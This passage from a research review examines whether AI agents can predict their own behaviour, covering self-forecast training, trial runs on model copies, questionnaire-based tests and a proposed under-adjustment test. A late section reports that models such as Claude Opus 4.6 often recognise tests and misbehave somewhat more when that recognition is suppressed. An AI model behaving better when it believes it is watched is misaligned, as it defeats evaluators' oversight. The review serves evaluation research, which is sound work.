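If a model lacks knowledge of its own habits, a developer could measure them and train the model on the results. But a model's forecasts and its behaviour depend on the same weights, so training that changes the forecasts can change the behaviour too. Igbinedion and colleagues found that models can learn different strategies for long problems, and a forecast of token use that was accurate for the old strategy could be wrong for the new one.

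Blandfort and Pawar measured this side effect in four models. They used many yes-or-no questions about attitudes and behaviour, in which "yes" sometimes indicates the behaviour and sometimes denies it. From the answers, they calculated how much more readily each model affirmed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This tendency differs between models much more than their overall rates of agreement do, so general knowledge of AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

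Each training example showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was its own measured rate. After training, the researchers measured the model's behaviour again on 40 categories of question left out of training. The table gives the correlations between its forecasts and its behaviour.

| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
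|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |

All four models predicted their own behaviour better after training. DeepSeek's and Gemma's behaviour barely changed, and their forecasts fitted the old and new behaviour about equally well. Qwen's forecasts fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so they partly described the model as it was before training.

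Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, which changed most. But Llama's forecasts correlated better with its new behaviour than with its old, possibly because training moved its behaviour towards the forecasts. These correlations also don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, making the forecast less accurate. In a hypothetical example, a model gives up correct answers under pushback 40% of the time, and its developer trains it to predict that rate. The training also makes the model slightly firmer, so it now gives way 28% of the time and its forecast of 40% is 12 points too high.

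The developer could measure the new rate and train again. Let *g*(*b*) be the model's actual rate after training to forecast a rate of *b*. The forecast is correct only at a fixed point, where *g*(*b*) = *b*. Suppose that *g*(*b*) = 16 + 0.3*b*, in percentage points, and that each round retrains the original model on the latest measured rate:

| Round | Forecast | Actual rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
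| 1 | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| 2 | 28% | 24.4% | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 24.4% | 23.3% | 1.1 points |

Here the rounds converge on about 23%, because moving the forecast by one point moves the behaviour by only 0.3 points. They would not converge if the behaviour moved at least as much as the forecast. For example, if *g*(*b*) = 68 − *b*, a model trained to forecast 40% gives way 28% of the time, and a model trained to forecast 28% gives way 40% of the time, so the developer alternates between the two forecasts indefinitely.

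Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so we don't know whether real models converge. Gemma's small change is encouraging, but Llama's large change suggests that some models would need several rounds. Each round requires new measurements, and the process may settle on behaviour that the developer did not choose.

The improvements also did not generalise far. On DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's forecasts about itself and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But training had also made Llama more typical, which raised the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from Llama becoming easier to predict. Gemma's gain after the same correction was larger (0.29), but the models' forecasts of their sycophancy and exam performance did not consistently improve.

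Training a model to predict single answers had equally narrow effects. The researchers repeated Binder and colleagues' method with 30,000 examples, and Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its own answers rose from 46% to 74%. Its forecasts of its behaviour across situations hardly improved, with the average correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model processing a prompt already contains information about its next answer, which training can teach it to report, but that no single step of processing contains information about how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. They did not test this hypothesis.

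Training a model to forecast its own behaviour can change that behaviour. A developer can avoid this by training a separate copy to make the forecasts and leaving the deployed model unchanged. The forecasts would lose little from the lack of self-knowledge, because models interpret other models' records about as well as their own. Ouyang and colleagues already use a separate predictor for token use, built from statistical models trained on past runs.

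### Running a copy of the model

In a trial run, the model does the task instead of forecasting what it would do. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares the two approaches on the question of what one would have decided without knowing a particular fact, which people find very hard to answer.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in versions that varied the person's race and gender. They also made the decisions with this information removed. They were then given the full version and asked to decide as if they didn't know the person's race or gender.

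The researchers measured answers in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". The next table shows the average distance between the answers and the decisions the models made without the information.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Imagine seeing only a redacted version, shown in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

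A difference of 1.34 logits moves a 50% chance of answering "yes" to 79%. Every instruction moved the models further from the decision they were supposed to reproduce, and asking directly for the hypothetical decision moved them furthest. This happened partly because the instruction made the models more or less likely to say "yes" whoever the person was.

The alternative was a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which can't see the current conversation. When Christian and Mazor gave both models the answer from a copy that had seen a properly redacted case, the models mostly adopted it. The models' decisions were then closer to those made without the redacted information than they were under any instruction or with no instruction. The remaining differences no longer significantly favoured any group.

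The models were worse at setting up the trial themselves. When asked to answer as if they didn't know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. The prompts they wrote often revealed the person's gender through a pronoun, and sometimes left out the question. A developer who wants a trial run should therefore write the prompt themselves.

A model can also reject its copy's answer. In a second experiment, the models judged 60 disputes between the user and another person, and received the verdict of a copy that had not been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. The copy accurately shows what the model would decide without being told which side is the user's, but not what it will decide after receiving the copy's verdict. The study covered only one-word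 decisions by these two models, neither of them recent.

A trial run on a copy of the model can replace a forecast when the copy receives everything that will shape the real decision and the trial does no harm. A decision made in response to a single prompt often meets both conditions. One trial shows only one possible answer, but 25 short calls take little compute and give an estimate of a rate near 50% with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

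For an agent, each trial is a complete run. If a run uses two million tokens, 25 trials use 50 million, and measuring the effect of a constraint takes another 25 trials without the constraint. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials. The trials also need realistic tools and users, and a sandbox in which deleting a database has no consequences. Simpler substitutes can fail, as the invented scenarios in Blandfort and Pawar's study mostly did. Long trials therefore make most sense before a developer deploys an agent on thousands of similar jobs, because the trials then use a small share of the total tokens. For a single job, one trial uses as many tokens as the job itself.

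A shorter trial may be enough when only one decision is uncertain. To find out whether an agent will ask for help after a failed search, a developer can write a conversation that ends with the failed search and have the model generate only the next step. If the conversation is 20,000 tokens long, 25 calls use about half a million tokens, a quarter of what one full run uses. The developer can then estimate how often the agent asks for help after a failed search, but still has to find out how often searches fail. The written conversation may also differ from those the agent would produce itself.

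## How should a self-report test be designed and read?

In a good test, researchers ask the model about one specific behaviour, do so in a separate conversation from the one where the behaviour occurs, and measure both the forecast and the behaviour with and without the constraint. Each of these choices affects the result. In one experiment, moving the question to a separate conversation removed all agreement between models' reports of their own sycophancy and their actual behaviour.

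### Broad traits and specific intentions

Researchers often give models personality questionnaires written for people, most commonly ones that measure the "Big Five" traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. These traits describe a person across all situations, so they predict any single action poorly even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares Big Five questionnaires with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape the intention to do something, and the intention predicts the act. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The matching intention item names the task: "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

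The researchers gave both kinds of question to 11 models and then tested the models' behaviour on four tasks. They repeated this in 54 conditions per model, varying the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and which of two opposite policies the questions concerned, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. In half of the experiment the task followed the questions in the same conversation, and in the other half it began in a new one. The table shows the correlations for the planned-behaviour questions. The last column shows how well each model's behaviour in the same conversation matched its behaviour in a new one.

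| Behaviour | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The Big Five questions predicted almost nothing. On the first three tasks, their best correlations were 0.06 to 0.07 even within one conversation.

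On sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar answers in both arrangements (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour changed. Kocielnik and colleagues think the questionnaire influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because a model asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. When the researchers pooled the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

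Changing the seed and temperature may create few lasting differences in behaviour for answers in another conversation to predict, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 character descriptions instead. The descriptions generally made the models' answers more consistent across conversations, but the correlation for sycophancy only rose to 0.09, and no model whose answers had lost their agreement with its behaviour regained it. Giving an agent a persona may therefore change how it describes itself without changing its behaviour to match.

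The implicit bias results show why the sign of a correlation matters. Models that reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias produced more stereotyped responses in both arrangements. A forecaster could use a stronger stated intention to predict more stereotyping, but would be misled by taking the answers at face value.

Across the first three tasks, the average correlation within one conversation was 0.40, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as human-level because intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47 in people. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from differences between people, while the model figure comes from differences between settings of the same model. The questions also asked about attitudes and intentions, which can differ from predictions, since a model can intend to hold firm and still expect to give way sometimes.

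### Which answers the format allows

Some tests force a model to choose between two options. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined how this affects how closely models' choices match their stated values. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs and ranked the values by how often the models chose each one. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas and correlated the two rankings.

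When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlations between their answers to the two varied widely. When they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlations rose substantially, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. But when they could give these answers in the dilemmas too, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models.

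The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which helps to explain both changes. This limits the stated values to comparisons where a model expressed a firm preference, but it can leave too few choices in the dilemmas to rank the values at all. A correlation of 0.7 therefore describes only the preferences a model stated, and at least 48% of each model's answers to the abstract questions were neutral.

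The options in a question put to an agent should match what the agent can do in the job. An agent that finds a conflict between two instructions can often stop or ask the user, and many runs in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments ended in neither harm nor refusal. An agent can't correctly forecast those runs if its only options are "comply" and "refuse". It would be better to ask how many runs out of 100 would end in each possible way.

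Testers still need to measure what a model does after telling it what it values. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt, the model's choices often moved further from that ranking, and they did so consistently for the Claude models.

### Preferences that predict advice but not effort

A self-report can predict one kind of behaviour well and another hardly at all. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred, and tested the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

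The models' preferences almost perfectly predicted which recipient they would advise a user to support, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The question about advice closely resembles the question about preference, which makes the agreement less surprising. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less (0.57 to 0.83).

Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. For one model, accuracy rose with its preference for the recipient at a rank correlation of 0.64, but only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. A rank correlation shows that two things rise together, but not by how much. Another model showed a similar pattern, one showed the reverse and two showed no clear relationship.

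On longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no significant effect when they compared the five most and five least preferred recipients, with 1,325 runs in each group on one set of tasks. Even if the runs were independent, the difference between the groups could have a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so the comparison would not detect an effect of half a point. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the donation, so effort may sometimes follow preference.

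A null result is easier to interpret when the same test detects an expected change. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered seven models rewards for good writing, using outcomes the models had ranked high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome had been offered preferred the text written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, they preferred that text 76.8% of the time. The judges could evidently detect better work, so the models' preferences had little or no effect on quality.

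Stated preferences can also make a model look more considerate than its choices do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when researchers asked about their preferences than when they played strategic games.

### A proposed test of under-adjustment

None of these studies adds a constraint and compares the change in forecast with the change in behaviour. The following test, which is a proposal, would do so:

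1. Choose one constraint, such as a token limit, and a varied set of tasks that the agent usually completes without it.
2. Set up the agent as it will run in deployment, with the same model version, system prompt, tools, memory and method of shortening a long conversation. Make a second version that differs only in the constraint.
3. Show a fresh copy of the model one version of the setup and one task, and ask how many of 100 runs would succeed. Use a different conversation for the other version.
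4. Run the agent many times on each task in each version, without mentioning the forecast.
5. Calculate baseline optimism and under-adjustment from the two average forecasts and the two success rates.

Small departures from the real setup can change how a model behaves. In Pandey's experiment, adding one rule about priority cut the rate at which an agent obeyed prohibitions by 62 points.

The forecasting copy should not see both versions in one conversation, because it could guess that the researchers expect a lower number for the constrained one. The test should also average over several wordings of the question, so that one unusual phrase doesn't determine the result. *Value Leakage* used four wordings to ask for a single rating. Naphade and colleagues asked for a probability distribution over what a "future version" of the model would conclude, which makes clear that the question calls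 for a forecast, not a decision.

Asking for the forecast in a separate copy keeps the question from altering the run. But some products will ask the agent for a forecast at the start of every job, which makes the question part of the deployment setup. Researchers can measure its effect by adding a group of runs in which the agent makes a forecast and then continues with the task. If 45% of runs succeed without the question and 55% succeed with it, asking has raised success by 10 percentage points. That may be a good reason to ask, but it doesn't make the original forecast more accurate.

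### Telling the three explanations apart

Suppose the test gives the figures from the first section's example, where a token limit lowers the forecast from 90% to 85% and the success rate from 80% to 45%. A forecast that allowed fully for the limit would have fallen by the same 35 points, to 55%. The three hypotheses that Poon and colleagues tested in people would each give a different reason why the forecast fell 30 points too little, and versions of their tests can help to distinguish between them.

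To test for inattention, researchers can vary whether the question mentions the limit. The forecasting copy should receive the full setup either way, since a model can't allow for a limit it hasn't been told about. One version of the question asks only for a forecast, while the other first points out the limit and asks how it might affect the run. If the reminder lowers the forecast to about 55%, the model had probably overlooked the limit. Any mention of a limit might make a model more cautious, so a third version should mention one that is too generous to matter. If that lowers the forecast just as much, the reminder has made the model more cautious in general.

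To test for discounting, researchers can ask the model by how many percentage points the limit will lower its success rate. Poon and colleagues could compare people's predictions only with their later ratings, but researchers testing a model can also compare its prediction with the measured drop.

Test designers should still collect a rating after the run, from a copy of the model that reads the record. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) offers a template, asking a model to predict the score a safety evaluator will give its answer, once before it answers and once with the answer in view. If the later estimate is accurate and the earlier one is not, the model can judge its behaviour but did not foresee it. Later ratings can be wrong too, because a copy that reads about a failed run may attribute the failure to the constraint even if it would have happened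 anyway.

A third check uses a statistical model to reweight the ratings:

log-odds of success = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × rated impact of the limit

The researchers fit this equation, with and without its last term (the ratings), on some tasks, then compare how well the two versions predict success on the remaining tasks. If the version with the ratings predicts better, the ratings contain information that the forecast left out. This works only if the limit affects some tasks more than others, because otherwise the ratings have no differences to explain.

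| | Inattention | Discounting | Overweighting of the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast after a reminder of the limit | Falls to about 55% | Stays near 85% | Stays near 85% |
| Impact rating before the run | About 35 points | About 5 points | About 35 points |
| Impact rating after the run | About 35 points | About 35 points | About 35 points |
| Do the ratings improve on the forecast? | Yes | Yes, if they still rank the tasks correctly | No, if the forecast already ranks the tasks by the limit's effect |

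A model could rate the limit's effect correctly and still leave it out of its forecast, even after a reminder. Its ratings would then be more accurate than its forecast, as they would be if it had overlooked the limit, but inattention would not be the cause.

Overweighting is also the hardest explanation to establish, because there is no agreed way to measure a model's intention. Researchers could instead vary the instructions, as Koehler and Poon varied their appeal to survey participants. For example, half of the system prompts could call the job crucial. If that raises predicted success by 10 points but actual success by only 2, the forecast gives too much weight to the aim. The test has to measure actual success as well as the forecast, because Zhou and Ackerman's results show that urging a model to do well can improve its work.

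### How many runs the test needs

With *n* independent runs in each setting, the standard error of the measured drop is

√[(*y*₀(1 − *y*₀) + *y*₁(1 − *y*₁)) / *n*]

For success rates of 80% and 45%, with 100 runs in each setting, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.16 + 0.2475) / 100] = 0.064, or about 6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 35-point drop runs from about 22 to 48 points. If the forecast fell by exactly 5 points, the interval for under-adjustment would run from about 17 to 43 points, clearly above zero.

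Forecasts also vary. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points and researchers collect 25 in each setting, the standard error of under-adjustment rises only slightly, from 6.4 to 7.0 points. Forecasts usually take less compute than runs, although Bai and colleagues found exceptions.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. Researchers would need about 320 runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting under-adjustment of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. At two million tokens a run, the total would be about 1.3 billion tokens.

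These calculations assume independent runs, but runs of the same task are more alike than runs of different tasks. Suppose the 100 runs in each setting consist of ten runs on each of ten tasks, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3. This correlation multiplies the variance of each measured rate by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. If the two settings used different tasks, the standard error of the drop would rise to about 12 points. Using the same tasks in both settings removes much of the extra error, because a hard task lowers both rates. The researchers can then calculate the drop for each task and estimate the uncertainty from how much those drops vary. For a developer who wants to generalise to new tasks, adding tasks usually helps more than repeating the same ones.

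Researchers should report the actual drop minus the predicted drop, and add the ratio of predicted to actual drop only when the actual drop is several times its standard error. In the example the ratio is 5/35, so the model allowed for about a seventh of the limit's effect. The ratio becomes unstable when the actual drop is small. If success really falls from 80% to 75%, the standard error of the drop with 100 runs per setting is 5.9 points, so the measured drop could easily be 1 point, 10 points or even −1. For a predicted drop of 5 points, the ratio would be 5, 0.5 or −5. The difference would be −4, 5 or −6 points, all of which correctly suggest that any under-adjustment is small.

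### Comparisons that show what the forecast adds

Even an accurate forecast may reflect the model's general knowledge of AI agents rather than knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar's controls, such as the generic-agent question and other models' answers, can test for this if researchers apply them to the predicted drop under the constraint as well as to the forecasts themselves. If adding the constraint lowers the model's forecast by 20 points both for itself and for AI agents in general, the predicted drop doesn't show any special self-knowledge.

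Comparing drops also removes any bias that shifts every forecast equally. If asking about "you" makes every forecast 15 points more flattering, those 15 points count towards baseline optimism and don't affect the predicted drop. The bias does not cancel when forecasts are already close to 0% or 100%, as many were in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

A noise ceiling matters when researchers test whether a model can tell which tasks a constraint will affect most. Suppose the true drop varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average success rates are again 80% and 45%. With 100 runs per task in each setting, a perfect forecaster would reach a correlation of about 0.84 with the measured drops. With ten runs, it would reach only about 0.44, so a model that scored 0.4 would be close to the best possible result.

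Under token limits, an agent's predictions about itself can also be compared with those of a statistical predictor. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a statistical model of how often language models succeed within different token budgets. At a budget of 4,096 tokens, its estimates of the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues' trained predictor gave 90% ranges for token use before a run. These contained the true figure 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the agent's own ranges, but they were also about twice as wide, which may explain much of the advantage. If such a predictor forecasts the effect of a limit more accurately than the agent does, a developer has little reason to ask the agent.

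### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would in deployment. Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from deployment, even when it does not say so, according to its system card (the report Anthropic published with the model), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common.

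Models may be increasingly likely to recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. For Claude Opus 4.8, thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two measures gave conflicting results on whether recognition had increased. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's methods, argues that the card underestimates recognition and that reading a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down.

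If an agent recognised that it was being tested, the test would usually understate its under-adjustment. Suppose the agent forecasts that it will avoid a forbidden tool in 98% of runs, whether or not the permitted tool works. Blocking the permitted tool lowers the actual rate from 98% to 90% in the test, but to 75% in deployment. The test would show under-adjustment of 8 points, when the figure in deployment was 23.

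If recognising a test improved a model's behaviour equally with and without the constraint, it would not affect the measured drop between the two. But a constraint can reveal the test, for instance when a tool that every company has is missing for no apparent reason. Researchers can reduce this risk by replaying real jobs and using constraints that occur naturally, such as a recorded outage at the company. They can also compare the test results with deployment logs from jobs in which the same constraint arose. Agreement between the results and the logs would be better evidence than the model not mentioning that it is being tested.

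System cards would be a natural place to publish such results, since they already report many tests of behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers honesty, agentic safety and broader alignment. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured such transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is reassuring about using them as judges, but a model could grade its own work fairly and still fail to predict what it will do.

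### What each result would justify

A self-report does not have to pass every part of the test to be useful, but different results justify different uses.

| Result | Use it would support |
|---|---|
| Forecasts rank tasks correctly but are too high | Deciding which jobs to check or test first |
| Forecasts are too high by the same amount with and without the constraint | Estimating success under that constraint after subtracting the excess |
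| Forecasts fall too little under the constraint | Estimating success only when the constraint is absent, and relying on measured rates when it is present |
| Generic-agent forecasts are just as accurate | Asking whichever model forecasts best, and treating the answer as an outside opinion |
| Answers match behaviour only within one conversation | Asking the agent to state its plan at the start of a run, if doing so improves what it does |
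| Forecasts match behaviour in both settings, on new tasks | Planning budgets and human supervision for similar jobs under that constraint |
| Forecasts are unrelated to behaviour | Collecting ideas about what might go wrong, which the developer then tests |

Each test result applies only to the model version, setup and constraint tested. An agent that correctly accounts for a token limit when predicting its behaviour may still ignore a missing tool, and a new system prompt can change both its predictions and its behaviour.

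Even a perfect match between forecast and behaviour in a test would not justify removing safeguards against rare, serious harm. If an agent predicts that it will never delete a customer's database, and it deletes none in 100 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 deletions in 10,000 jobs.
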